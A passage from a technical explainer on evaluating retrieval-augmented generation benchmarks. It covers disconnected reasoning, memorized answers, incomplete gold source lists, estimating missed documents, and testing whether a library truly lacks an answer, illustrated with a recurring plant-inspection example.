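5. A model writes out the reasoning, and questions with the wrong number of steps are dropped. A model also rates whether the passages are necessary and sufficient and whether the answer is correct and unique.

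For the inspection library, step 2 might find a news report that gives the Gdansk repair cost. Answering a question about the total for all three plants would then require that report as well as D5 and D6. The question could not be answered from the library alone. The makers intended this because they also wanted to test abstention.

To look for shortcuts, the team supplied all the needed passages, including the new ones, and ran the DiRe probe with four models. Under the probe, models kept up to 96.7 percent of their normal F1 score on MultiHop-RAG but at most 23.6 percent on CRUMQs. The team reports these figures as the share of questions that disconnected reasoning can answer, which is not strictly what the ratios measure. The models' normal scores reached 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG but only 31.9 on CRUMQs.

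That second number is worrying, since the models were given all the evidence. The questions may be hard. But F1 measures word overlap here, so it penalizes a correct answer in different words far more when the expected answer is a sentence than when it is "yes". Some expected answers may also be wrong. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote and checked the questions, a rating of 1 out of 2 was enough to pass, and the team reviewed only an unspecified number by hand.

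The comparison also favors the newer dataset because, by 2025, models could have read MultiHop-RAG's 2023 articles in training. Later models could likewise have read the articles behind CRUMQs. Even new articles were not a complete safeguard. Given only the original corpus, GPT-5 answered 18 percent of CRUMQs correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19 percent. Either the models knew or guessed those answers, or the corpus contained them.

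CRUMQs are still good evidence that dataset makers can greatly reduce disconnected reasoning. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the two datasets differ in age and answer format.

### Testing for answers from memory

The simplest check is to ask each question without any documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, found that GPT-5 could answer 50 percent of a HotpotQA sample this way and 63 percent of a sample from WikiHop, another multi-document set. They recommend reporting two numbers:

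leakage = accuracy with no documents

answerability = accuracy with the gold documents − accuracy with no documents

A good test has low leakage and high answerability. If the model answers half of the questions from memory, even a poor search step appears to work well.

One remedy is to drop the questions that models can answer without documents. *RECON* (2026) gave 1,604 questions to three models without documents and removed the 190 that several of them answered correctly. Because of this filtering, those three models will do badly without documents on the remaining questions, so a test maker should measure leakage again with a different model.

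Another remedy is to replace the names with invented ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do this in the question, the answer and the documents. GPT-5's accuracy without documents fell to 1.4 percent on HotpotQA and 11.4 percent on WikiHop. But on HotpotQA its accuracy with the gold documents also fell, from 84 to 43 percent. Some of that drop is because GPT-5 could no longer rely on memory, but the replacements probably damaged some questions too. When Tao and colleagues rewrote the evidence for 73 MuSiQue questions with invented names, the average accuracy of three newer models with the full text fell only from 94.9 to 93.0 percent.

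A maker can also keep the names and change the value. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) puts a placeholder where the answer belongs and fills it with several values in turn. Invoice D5 might give 40,000 euros in one run, 52,000 in the next and 71,000 in the third. A system that reads the invoice will change its answer each time, while one that relies on memory or a lucky guess will be right at most once. The maker must also change the figure in every other document that mentions it, or the documents will contradict each other.

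Even when names are invented, a system can still choose an answer because it is the right type. In the 73-question experiment, deleting one gold paragraph prevented a right answer 23 percent of the time with the original questions and 58 percent with rewritten evidence. Tao and colleagues then added complete false trails. For example, if the question concerns a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, the text also describes one by his nephew, in a different museum. The false trails raised the figure to 91 percent. On the full set of 790 questions, it rose from 27.4 to 94.4 percent.

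### Checking the manager's question

Together, these methods give a set of checks that a maker can run on any question before using it. For the manager's question about failed inspections and repair costs, they would look like this:

| Documents supplied | Result if the question is sound |
|---|---|
| None | No correct plants or costs |
| One gold document at a time | One or two of the five nuggets |
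| The whole library except one gold document | The facts from that document disappear |
| The whole library except all the gold documents | Almost nothing correct remains |
| The whole library except an irrelevant document | The full answer |
| The whole library with invented names and figures | The full answer, with the new names and figures |

The question would fail at least two of these checks. Without the email D4, the system can still name Gdansk because D7 is a copy of that email, so the maker has to remove both. Without D1, the system may still report that Leeds failed, because the library contains a repair invoice for Leeds. The invoice doesn't mention a failed inspection, but a system that lists every plant with a repair invoice would still get two of the three plants and both costs.

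A misleading document would block that shortcut. Suppose the test library also had an invoice for routine repairs at Turin, which passed its inspection. A system that took every repair as a sign of failure would list Turin, and only the inspection reports would show the error. A test maker who can't add documents to a real library could look for a year in which some plants had repairs without failing inspection.

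Each removal should leave the rest of the library in place, or the maker won't notice other documents that contain the same fact. CoverSynth's necessity check did not leave it in place. In a library of 500,000 documents, the maker can block the gold documents and let the system search everything else.

Short answers need extra care because a model can guess them. Even when a yes-or-no question needs both documents, a model given only one will be right about half the time. The test maker should repeat such runs with the facts changed so that the correct answer reverses.

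Altered documents can also create a shortcut. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which a system has to tell complete evidence from a broken chain. Test makers often break the chain by changing a name in the second document only. On 2,214 such HotpotQA pairs, a program that judged how natural each passage looked, without following the chain, ranked the complete version higher almost every time (0.997, where 0.5 is chance). The remedy is to add a third version with the new name in both documents, which keeps the chain intact. If a test maker changes Leeds to "Ardmoor" in D5 alone, the system should decline to answer the valve question. If she changes it in D1 as well, the system should answer 40,000 euros. A system that declines both times is probably reacting to the strange name.

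### How one summary can spoil the question

Now suppose someone adds a thirteenth document, a yearly safety summary. It reports that Leeds, Porto and Gdansk failed their inspections, that the first two repairs cost 40,000 and 65,000 euros, and that the Gdansk bill has not arrived. The question, the right answer and the gold record stay the same, but a system can now answer completely from the summary alone.

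A system that finds only the summary gets all five nuggets but a source recall of zero, while one that reads the five original documents gets the same answer and perfect source recall. Anyone who looks only at the answers will conclude that both systems can combine evidence.

Removing all the gold documents at once would reveal the problem, because the answer would stay complete. Supplying them one at a time would miss it, because the summary isn't among them. The removal check takes only one run per question, so a maker can repeat it whenever the library changes.

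The maker could then hide the summary during the test, replace the question, or keep the question and label it as single-document. A summary that listed only the failed plants would be less of a problem, because it would make D1, D2 and D4 unnecessary but the system would still have to find the invoices.

### Are shortcuts a fault if real libraries have them?

The manager would be glad to find the yearly summary, and a system that ignored it to assemble five other documents would waste her time. Real questions often contain redundant clues, and real libraries contain many copies and summaries. A test that removes all of these may measure a skill that users seldom need. Tao and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that their invented names and planned chains do not cover the full range of natural information needs.

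The objection is right about tests of overall usefulness, which should keep shortcuts as common as they are in the real library. But it doesn't justify treating a high score as evidence that a system combines documents. This will matter to the manager in January, when the inspections are finished but nobody has written the summary, so the system can't take the answer from it.

Memory supports the objection less than summaries do. A model may have memorized facts about Wikipedia subjects, but its training data usually doesn't include a company's invoices. Public tests that give credit for memorized answers therefore overstate how well a system will do on private files. Any figure the model has memorized about the company may also be out of date.

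Removing shortcuts may also change how models rank, and so which system a company buys. Tao and colleagues compared 16 models on 216 questions about long documents and on new questions built with false trails. With multiple-choice answers, the gap between the best and worst model grew from 13.9 points on the original questions to 59.2 on the new ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first on the original questions but twelfth on an open-ended version of the new ones, while Claude Opus 5 moved from second to first. The new questions also differed in content, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from removing shortcuts.

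A company can serve both aims by keeping its natural questions and using the checks to sort them. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) similarly separates correct answers into those a model gives from memory, those that need the gold documents, and those it reaches only by searching repeatedly. The company could report one score for all questions and another for those a model can't answer from memory or any single document. If the second group is too small to compare systems, the company can add constructed questions to that group alone.

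False trails needn't look artificial. A company with many plants has similar invoices, inspection reports from several years, and records of repairs unrelated to a failed inspection. Someone writing test questions from these documents can often find a false trail by looking for the document a careless employee would pick up.

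## Has the system found every relevant source?

To measure source recall, a test maker needs a list of every document a complete answer requires, and nobody has one for a large library. She can quickly check whether a particular document is relevant, but to be sure she hasn't missed any, she would have to read all the others.

Gaps in the gold list can make a score too low or too high. In the inspection library, a system that finds D7, the copy of the email, instead of D4 scores only 0.80 on source recall even if it finds the other four gold documents.

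Simply adding D7 to the list doesn't fix this. The list then has six documents and the system has found five of them, so its recall rises only to 0.83. A system that found the original five documents falls from 1.00 to 0.83, although it missed nothing. The test maker should instead record D4 and D7 as alternatives and count requirements rather than documents:

source recall = requirements met by at least one document found / all requirements

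Both systems then score 5/5.

An overlooked document can do more damage. Suppose D9, which looked like an ordinary travel report, mentions in its last paragraph that an engineer went to Lyon because the plant there had failed its inspection. The gold list and the expected answer are now both wrong, and the system with the better search gets the lower score:

| Documents found | F1 with the old list | F1 after adding D9 |
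|---|---|---|
| The five listed documents | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| The five listed documents and D9 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

A marker using the old answer would also think Lyon was made up, and the same kind of gap can make a wrong refusal look right.

### A library written around its questions

People who build a synthetic library can avoid part of this problem because they decide where each fact goes. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, released in May 2026, 20 of the 500 questions about the synthetic company library test completeness. For each one, a language model wrote a group of 4 to 10 documents with the whole group in view, spreading the facts so that no single document gave the full answer. A model then removed any documents the answer didn't need. The final gold lists contain 2 to 10 documents, averaging 6.5.

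Even here, one of the other half million documents may contain a relevant fact by accident. The makers therefore pooled the results of a keyword search, a search by meaning, and an agent that explores the folders with command-line tools. Three judge models sorted the pooled documents and the gold documents into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Likely example for the manager's question |
|---|---|---|
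| Required | The answer needs it | D1, Leeds failed |
| Valid | Relevant but not necessary | D3, Turin passed |
| Invalid | No help | D11, on training |

The gold list contains only required documents, but a system is not penalized for returning other valid documents. This is fairer to a system that returns D7 as well as D4. But if D7 counts only as valid, a system that returns it instead of D4 still gets a recall of only 0.80.

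The voting rules favor the existing list. A gold document stays unless a majority of the three judges call it invalid, and a new document needs a majority to be added. If even one judge's labels match the original list, that list stays unchanged. Suppose each judge independently has a 70 percent chance of recognizing a missing document. A majority would recognize it 78 percent of the time, but all three would only 34 percent of the time (0.7³). The rule protects the list from one judge's mistake, but it also keeps out many documents that belong there.

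For the first release, the makers discarded every question whose list had needed a correction and drew the final 500 from the rest. This makes the remaining lists more reliable, but it probably also favors questions whose evidence is easy to separate from the rest of the library. The makers call the lists "revisable hypotheses" and collect later corrections for future versions. Until the next version, they score every system on the leaderboard against the original list. This keeps scores comparable, but a system gets no credit for finding a document missing from the list.

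The makers tested the three searches from the pool, with GPT-5.4 writing and marking the answers:

| Search | All questions: correct | All questions: recall | Completeness questions: correct | Completeness questions: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 68.8% | 68.4% | 40% | 46.5% |
| Meaning | 51.4% | 46.0% | 40% | 33.4% |
| Agent | 60.6% | 55.8% | 35% | 59.0% |

Completeness questions had the lowest average rate of correct answers, although a single question accounts for the difference between 35 and 40 percent. Questions that avoided their source's vocabulary were nearly as hard, with 33 to 45 percent correct. They also had lower recall, at 25 to 43 percent, even though each had only one gold document. So a long gold list is only one reason a search can be difficult.

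The agent had the best recall on completeness questions, possibly because it could look through neighboring files after finding a relevant one. It had up to ten minutes per question, while the other searches took a fraction of a second. Its extra recall didn't produce more correct answers, because one missing document can spoil a count or a list. Even a system with a 90 percent chance of finding each document would find a full set of six or seven only about half the time.

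### Estimating what every search missed

Pooling can add only documents that at least one of the searches returns. The recall figures from *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* give a rough idea of how many documents escape all three. Suppose the unrecorded documents are as hard to find as the recorded ones, and the searches fail independently. For completeness questions, the chance that all three miss a document is:

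(1 − 0.465)(1 − 0.334)(1 − 0.590) = 0.15

The same calculation gives 0.04 for the basic questions and 0.30 for those that avoid the source's vocabulary. The true figures are probably higher because the searches share weaknesses. For instance, the agent's main tools look for matching text, so both the agent and the keyword search can miss a source when the wording is unfamiliar. A pool is therefore least reliable for questions that avoid the source's vocabulary, which are also the questions where a test maker most needs it.

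A test maker who has no trusted gold documents to calculate recall from can use the overlap between two searches instead. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in this way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If one search finds n₁ relevant documents, another finds n₂, and m documents appear in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

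Suppose a keyword search of a larger library finds 20 relevant inspection documents. A search by meaning finds 15, including 12 of those 20, so it found 60 percent of what the keyword search found. If it also found 60 percent of all the relevant documents, there would be 15/0.6, or 25, in total. The two searches found 23 different documents between them, so about two would still be missing.

For this to work, the library must stay the same between searches, and the marker must judge relevance correctly and recognize copies. The second search must also be no more likely to find the relevant documents the first search found than the ones it missed. This last assumption is usually false, since some documents are easy for every search to find and others are hard.

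The error can be large. Suppose there are 40 relevant documents, and each search has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each search finds 20 documents, and 16.4 appear in both. The formula gives a total of 24.4. Together the searches have found 23.6, so the test maker would conclude that about one document is missing when about 16 are.

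The travel report D9 is a hard document of this kind, because searches for inspection reports tend to miss it, whatever method they use. When searches tend to miss the same documents, the estimate is only a minimum, but when they specialize in different kinds of documents, their results overlap little and the estimate is too high.

A third search can expose the problem. In the example with 25 documents, if a third search finds five new relevant ones, the estimate of two was wrong. This check works best when the third search is very different from the others, such as asking each plant manager for documents.

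### Lists that people researched three times

Current systems are good at compiling complete lists from the open web. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this in January, when the best F1 was 81.9. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page gives an F1 of 95.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 94.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

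Expert annotators wrote the test's 900 tasks by hand. One task is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85 percent, according to World Bank data for 2023. To check each answer, three reviewers first researched the question without seeing the proposed answer. The test makers then compared the reviewers' findings with that answer. If the findings and the answer differed, someone decided whether the answer, the reviewer or the question was at fault, and the makers dropped ambiguous questions.

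The first phase makes this a much better check than having reviewers approve a finished list. A reviewer who sees a list of four countries can verify each one but has no particular reason to think of a fifth.

Gupta and colleagues sort the replies into four classes. If the right answer is Leeds, Porto and Gdansk, the classes look like this, with the results for the best agent at the time, Google's Gemini Deep Research:

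| Class | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Leeds, Porto, Gdansk | 66.1% |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Leeds, Porto, Gdansk, Turin | 10.3% |
| Partially correct | Leeds, Porto | 13.7% |
| Fully incorrect | Turin | 10.0% |

Gupta and colleagues call the gap between the average F1 of 81.9 and the 66.1 percent of fully correct replies the "Last Mile Problem". The partly correct lists seem to have more wrong with them than the missing obscure item or two that this name implies. Fully correct replies contribute 66.1 points to the average F1 and fully incorrect ones contribute nothing, so the other 24 percent of replies must supply the remaining 15.8 points. Their average F1 is therefore about 0.66, roughly what a list with half the right items and no wrong ones would score. Some of these replies may be to questions with a single answer, where naming an extra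 candidate scores zero, so the actual lists could be somewhat better than this.

For the same reason, a user can't tell from an F1 of 95 how many lists she can rely on. If the imperfect replies average 66, about 85 percent of the lists are exactly right. If they average 90, only half are. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) reports the share of lists that are exactly right. In its August run, Claude Opus 5 gave a complete list with no extras for 574 of 745 questions, or 77.0 percent. That figure isn't comparable with the F1 scores, partly because the model could read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages.

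At these levels, errors in the gold lists begin to matter. If 3 percent of the lists are wrong, even a perfect system can't get more than about 97 percent of them exactly right. The test then can't show which of two systems is better if they score 95.0 and 94.2.

### Knowing when to stop

A system can produce an incomplete list because it stopped searching too soon. Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that apparently held all the airport data it needed, but gave up when it could not open the file. The Gemini agent had the same problem but kept looking and got part of the answer. A system can also make the opposite mistake and add doubtful items in case some are right.

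OpenRouter measured how much further searching helps by limiting the number of turns. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 with a search engine called Parallel:

| Maximum number of turns | Complete lists | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8% | $0.12 |
| 5 | 58.0% | $0.74 |
| 25 | 77.0% | $3.32 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 25 turns costs another 2.58 dollars per question and increases the share of complete lists by 19 points, or about 14 dollars for each additional complete list. That price could be reasonable for a safety audit but far too high for an office quiz. A limit on turns also doesn't show whether the model can tell when its list is complete. In one run, the question was which universities appeared in three different rankings. The model never searched separately for one of the rankings, returned two of the five universities, and reported 55 percent confidence. That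 figure apparently reflected some chance that the list was incomplete, but the model answered anyway.

For the manager's question, a system can have a better reason to stop searching. If it first finds a list of the company's plants, it can look for each plant's inspection result and stop when it has them all. D3, the report that Turin passed, is not a gold document, but the system needs it to rule out Turin. A test that treats D3 as irrelevant penalizes a system for checking Turin. The "valid" class in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* avoids this penalty.

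Many questions have no such list. If the manager wants to know which customers complained about late deliveries, the system can only keep trying different searches until several in a row return nothing new. A test maker can still judge the decision to stop by recording when the system finds each required document. A system that has found everything after six searches and stops after eight stops at a reasonable point. If it stops after four, it has stopped too early, which needs a different fix from running thirty searches without finding the last document.

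### Documents found, used and cited

Phanse, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MSRS*, separated failures of search from failures of writing by changing which documents the model received. Their questions call for summaries of 200 to 300 words that draw on several chapters of a story or several meeting transcripts. A judge model compared each summary with a reference. For GPT-4o, the scores were:

| Documents supplied | Stories | Meetings |
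|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 39.5 |
| The most relevant gold document | 57.0 | 49.1 |
| The results of a strong search | 59.9 | 46.9 |
| All the gold documents | 68.2 | 53.7 |

Imperfect search lowered GPT-4o's score by about 8 points on the stories and 7 on the meetings. On the meetings, one well-chosen transcript was more useful than the three the search returned. This may be partly because the search found only 32 percent of the gold transcripts on average.

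GPT-4o still left things out when it was given all the gold transcripts, as if search had been perfect. Annotators read 20 of the resulting meeting summaries and found that 35 percent omitted many major details. Newer models combine the documents better. With all the gold documents, GPT-5 scored 81.1 on the stories and 60.8 on the meetings. Not all of the gap between these scores and 100 is error, because a good summary can reasonably emphasize different things from the reference.

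Phanse and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the entire collection of stories at once, so source recall was perfect. It scored 61.3, compared with 70.6 when a search picked the chapters and 76.7 with only the gold chapters. With the full collection, the model overlooked or confused much of what it had received.

A gold list can also be too long. The *MSRS* story questions average 8.8 gold chapters each, and the stories have about nine chapters, so the list for a question seems to include nearly the whole story. A search that correctly picked the three chapters about one character would have a recall of about a third.

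A related problem with scientific surveys is that each bibliography is one expert's selection. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents the topics of 72 published surveys and compared the papers they found with those the experts had cited. The best agent found 20.9 percent of the cited papers. In a later test, newer agents found at most 25.1 percent, mainly by listing more papers. These figures probably exaggerate the failure, since a second expert would also have cited somewhat different papers. Comparing two independent surveys of the same topic would show what recall a competent person achieves.

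Within a single test, the maker can separate three sets of documents. The search log shows which ones the system found. To see which it used, she can remove one document at a time and check whether the answer changes. The citations are in the answer. Suppose a system returns D1 to D6 and replies with the two costs for Leeds and Porto, but leaves out Gdansk:

| Measure | Gold documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|
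| Found | D1, D2, D4, D5, D6 | 5/5 |
| Used | D1, D2, D5, D6 | 4/5 |
| Cited | D5, D6 | 2/5 |

The engineer doesn't need to change the search and can instead find out why the model didn't use the email. She should also get the model to cite the inspection reports, because the invoices alone don't establish that the plants failed. When she tests which documents the system used, she has to remove copies such as D4 and D7 together.

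Source recall also depends on which documents the system submits. The two simpler searches in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* always submitted ten documents, and on average about nine were invalid. The agent chose which documents to submit, and only two were invalid. Over all the questions, the agent had lower source recall than the keyword search (55.8 against 68.4 percent), yet its answers contained more of the expected facts (61.1 against 56.0 percent). The keyword search's invalid documents may have distracted the model. The agent may also have learned facts from documents that it read but did not submit, so it is worth keeping the full log.

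### An exhaustive list or a sample of key facts

Gupta and colleagues want exhaustive lists because a user who asks for every clinical trial of a certain kind won't be satisfied with most of them. No such list exists for broader requests. *DRACO* (2026) takes its tasks from what users asked Perplexity's research product, and experts list the points for marking each answer. This resembles marking by nuggets, since the experts need to know what a good answer should contain but don't have to prove that nothing else is relevant.

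A test maker can estimate recall from a random sample of relevant documents, without a complete list. If she has 40 such documents and the system finds 32, its estimated recall is 0.80, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. But she can't use the sample to decide whether an unlisted item in the answer is a discovery or an error, or to certify that any single answer is complete.

The sample also has to be random, and an expert's list of key points rarely is. Experts usually think of the prominent facts, which are often the easiest to find, so the measured recall will tend to be too high. Reading documents at random would avoid this bias but is impractical for rare topics. If 20 documents in a library of 500,000 are relevant, a random sample of 1,000 will contain 0.04 of them on average. Planting new documents, as *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* does with its groups, gives the test's maker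 a known sample, but planted documents may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

The manager needs to know about every plant that failed, so a sample of key facts isn't enough for her question. A sample is the better choice for a request such as "What have we learned about plant safety?", because two good answers could draw on largely different documents.

### A fixed corpus or the live web

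Test makers also disagree about where the system should search. *DeepSearchQA* uses the live web, which includes obstacles that a real researcher meets, such as files that won't open. Because web pages change or disappear, Gupta and colleagues ask about dated sources, such as a particular year's statistics, and accept that they will still have to review the answers periodically. The questions are also public, so models can memorize the answers.

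With a fixed corpus, everyone searches the same documents, and corrections to the list of relevant documents stay valid. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* uses a fixed set of web pages that includes relevant pages people have verified and misleading pages its makers deliberately added. Researchers can compare models using the same search engine, or compare search engines using the same model.

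The main objection to testing on a small, curated corpus is that it is too easy to search. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* supports this, since recall fell for both keyword search and search by meaning as the library grew from 5,000 documents to half a million. But in *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues found that research agents trained on local collections did as well on live search as agents trained on the live web. Training locally also reduced the waiting time for searches by a factor of 233. Their result concerns training rather than testing, but it suggests that a well-built local collection can require much the same search skills as the web.

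A fixed corpus is the natural choice for a company library. The company can copy the library on a certain date and run every system on that copy. It should repeat this from time to time because the library grows, and a gold list made in January will miss invoices that arrive in March.

### When is a gold list good enough?

A gold list doesn't have to be complete if its gaps can't change the decision that depends on it. Suppose the lists for all the questions in a test contain 100 documents, all relevant, and system A finds 80 of them while system B finds 75. If the lists lack ten relevant documents, and B found all ten while A found none, the true recall is 80/110 (0.73) for A and 85/110 (0.77) for B, so the incomplete lists put the wrong system ahead. If fewer than five documents were missing, B could not catch up. A lead is safe as long as it is larger than the number of documents that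 could be missing.

To estimate how many relevant sources the lists could be missing, the test maker can draw a random sample of questions and ask people who didn't build the lists to search again, using a method that didn't contribute to the pool and looking past the first ten results. The judges should see the new documents mixed with known relevant and irrelevant ones, so that they can't tell which are new. DeepSearchQA's reviewers have already done independent searches of this kind, and publishing their separate lists would let others calculate the overlap.

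The maker can also test whether the pool is unfair to new systems. She removes the gold documents that only one search contributed and scores that search against the shorter list. If it drops from first place to third, a new system that finds as many documents the others miss would also be ranked too low, because nobody has judged those documents.

The number of questions to check depends on how close the systems' scores are. If a repeat search for 30 questions finds no missing documents, up to about 10 percent of the lists could still have a gap that such a search would expose. If the same is true for 300 questions, the limit is about 1 percent. A company choosing between systems with recalls of 0.60 and 0.85 can probably stop at 30, but a public leaderboard whose best systems are less than a point apart needs hundreds.

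## How can a test be sure that the documents hold no answer?

To show that a library holds no answer to a question, a test maker would have to rule out every document, whereas one document is enough to show that it does hold an answer. In a large library she has to rely on searches, and she may find nothing because she used the wrong words, such as English ones when the Gdansk invoice is in Polish.

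Several documents can also supply an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose a budget report says that the three repairs cost 135,000 euros in total, and invoices D5 and D6 add up to 105,000 euros. None of these documents states the cost of the Gdansk repair, but a system can subtract to get 30,000 euros, so the library answers the question. A checker who judges one document at a time would miss this. Checking every pair isn't practical either, since 500,000 documents form about 125 billion pairs.

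### Five ways to take the answer away

| Method | Example from the inspection library | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the gold documents | Remove D5 and ask what the Leeds repair cost | Another document or the model's memory may supply the answer |
| Supply irrelevant documents | Ask the same question and give the model only D8 to D12 | Most models notice |
| Ask about something outside the library | Ask about a repair made after the library's last update | The library or the model may know about it anyway |
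| Alter the question or the passages | Ask why Turin failed | The change may leave the question answerable |
| Leave one part unanswered | Ask for every repair cost when the Gdansk cost is missing | Many marking schemes have no place for a partial answer |

The simplest method is to delete the passages that support the answer, but this does not remove every answer. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) deleted the gold passages for 400 questions from each of three multi-document datasets and gave an agent two kinds of search. With a standard search by keywords and meaning, the agent still answered an average of 10.5 percent of the questions correctly. With a search that let it set exact conditions, such as requiring two names to appear together, the average was 9.0 percent.

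These leaks were most common on HotpotQA, at 18.0 percent with the standard search, compared with 3.8 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Memory probably doesn't explain that difference, because the model could answer about 60 percent of the questions in each dataset without any documents. More likely, other HotpotQA passages repeated the deleted facts or made the answers easy to guess. Zeng and colleagues sensibly counted leaks separately from wrong answers. If they had counted every reply except a refusal as an error, the standard search's error rate would have been 23.3 percent instead of 12.8.

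Deleting a document can also change the right answer without making the question unanswerable. If the test maker removes the email D4 and its copy D7, nothing in the library shows that Gdansk failed its inspection. A system that lists only Leeds and Porto has then reported every failure in the documents and has no reason to admit a gap. The test maker has to ask about the missing fact, as in "What did the Gdansk repair cost?"

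Supplying irrelevant documents makes it much easier to check that they hold no answer, because somebody can read everything the model sees. Brehme and Jatowt (2026) chose this method in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* because checking the whole corpus would have taken much more work. They gave three models five passages that resembled the gold ones but didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognized that the passages were insufficient more than 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5-nano did so about 94 percent of the time. When small, cheap models score this well, the test can hardly distinguish between better systems. It also leaves out the search, so it can't show whether a system gives up too early or keeps looking until it finds something misleading.

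A test maker can ask about something outside the library by using newer material. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a generator that picks out key phrases from a library, finds recent news about them and writes questions from the articles. Three models from 2024 responded acceptably to 77 to 97 percent of these questions.

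*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the changing wiki of the video game *Minecraft* in a similar way. Its library contains 2,642 pages from March 31, 2025, and its 300 unanswerable questions come from pages that players created later. One question is how much protection copper horse armor gives. The answer is 4 points. The old pages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, so a search returns plenty of related text but not the answer. Gemma 4 31B answered that the documents didn't cover copper, while Llama 3.3 70B, which was given no documents, gave a made-up value of 8 points.

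The questions also begin with a short scene from the game, based on the old pages, which draws the search toward familiar but insufficient material. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenes, all ten models they tested abstained more often. Realistic context may therefore make it harder for models to recognize that the documents hold no answer.

Dates alone don't guarantee that the answer is missing, because a new page may repeat an old fact. Thakur and colleagues also ask models the questions without documents, in case the new pages were in their training data.

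### Checking that the answer is missing

Most test makers search the library for each question and have a model read the results. Peng and colleagues check the retrieved passages one by one, while CRUMQs checks the top ten. Thakur and colleagues also search for the answer itself, which is useful because it could find a document that shares almost no words with the question. In the inspection library, that would mean searching for "Gdansk repair 30,000 euros" as well as "What did the Gdansk repair cost?"

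A model can also act as an adversary and try to answer the question, as in Sharma and colleagues' method. An adversary that searched well enough could find the budget report and do the subtraction. But if it fails, the test maker knows only that this model didn't find an answer. A stronger system might find one, and marking such systems correctly matters most.

Human reviewers can catch other problems. Thakur and colleagues reviewed all their unanswerable questions and dropped 21 that were badly formed, including some about items that have never existed in the game. They found no questions that the old pages answered. When there are too many documents to read, though, reviewers depend on searches as much as models do.

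The number of errors that remain depends on the method of writing questions as well as on the check. Let q be the share of draft questions that the library can in fact answer, and d the share of these that the check catches. If the check never rejects a good question, the share of mislabeled questions in the finished test is:

e = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose a check catches 70 percent of the answerable drafts. If 30 percent of the drafts are answerable, 11 percent of the finished questions will be wrongly labeled unanswerable. If only 2 percent are answerable, 0.6 percent will be. Writing questions about events after the library's last update should keep the share of answerable drafts low, while having a model guess what the library lacks probably makes it much higher. The remaining errors will mostly be questions whose answers are hard to find.

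In a few settings, a test maker can be nearly certain that the documents hold no answer, because the collection is small enough to read in full. *RECTIFY* (2026) uses 30 short documents about ten fictional companies, and 16 of its 100 questions have no answer in those documents. Results from 30 documents may not hold for a collection of 500,000.

Test designers can also use an outside register to confirm that the documents hold no answer. *MuninAI* (2026) has a test of 100 requests for papers missing from its library, 80 of which cite invented DOIs, the identifiers that publishers give to papers. The makers confirmed with Crossref, a DOI registry, that these 80 DOIs didn't exist. The model Qwen3.8 correctly refused all 100 requests. But no such register lists every fact in a company's library.

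In a second *MuninAI* test, the system answers the same questions with the source document in the library and again without it, while everything else stays the same. If it gives the same answer both times, the test maker knows to look for a copy or suspect the model's memory. Deleting the document doesn't prove that the answer is gone from the library.

The test's builder can also use the systems under test to find answers she missed. Whenever a system answers a supposedly unanswerable question, somebody should read the documents it cites. If they support the answer, she moves the question to the answerable set and rescores every system. This takes much less time than reviewing the whole library, and people read the documents most likely to expose an error.

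### When only one part is missing

CRUMQs calls a question partially unanswerable when the documents answer only part of it, as with the manager's question. A test maker can create one by starting with a complete answer and deleting a single fact, while keeping the document that reveals the gap. If the library had a Gdansk invoice, for instance, she could remove it and keep the email D4, which shows a failure and therefore probably a repair.

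With three invoices, she could make eight versions of the library, from one with every cost to one with none. A system that always warns that a cost is missing would be wrong on the complete version, and one that never warns would be wrong on the other seven. To mark the answers, she would record for each version which facts a system should report and which costs it should say are missing.

Some tests don't allow a useful partial answer to the manager's question. In *RefusalBench*, for example, a model may answer only if the documents support a complete answer. Otherwise, it must reply with only a code for the reason. A model that followed this rule would withhold the three failures and the two known costs, which are most of what the manager wants.

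### RefusalBench's six defects

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, began with 200 questions that models could answer and introduced six kinds of defect:

| Defect | How it might look in the inspection library |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | An invoice for "the plant" could refer to Leeds or Porto |
| Contradiction | Two invoices give different costs for the same repair |
| Missing information | The Leeds invoice no longer gives an amount |
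| False premise | The question asks why Turin failed |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average of three costs, and the library has two |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which plant has the better manager |

Each defect has a mild, a medium and a severe version. A model should refuse to answer when the defect is medium or severe. A mild defect should generally leave the question answerable, as when one document gives the Leeds cost as 40,000 euros and another as "about 40,000". The mild versions help identify systems that refuse too readily.

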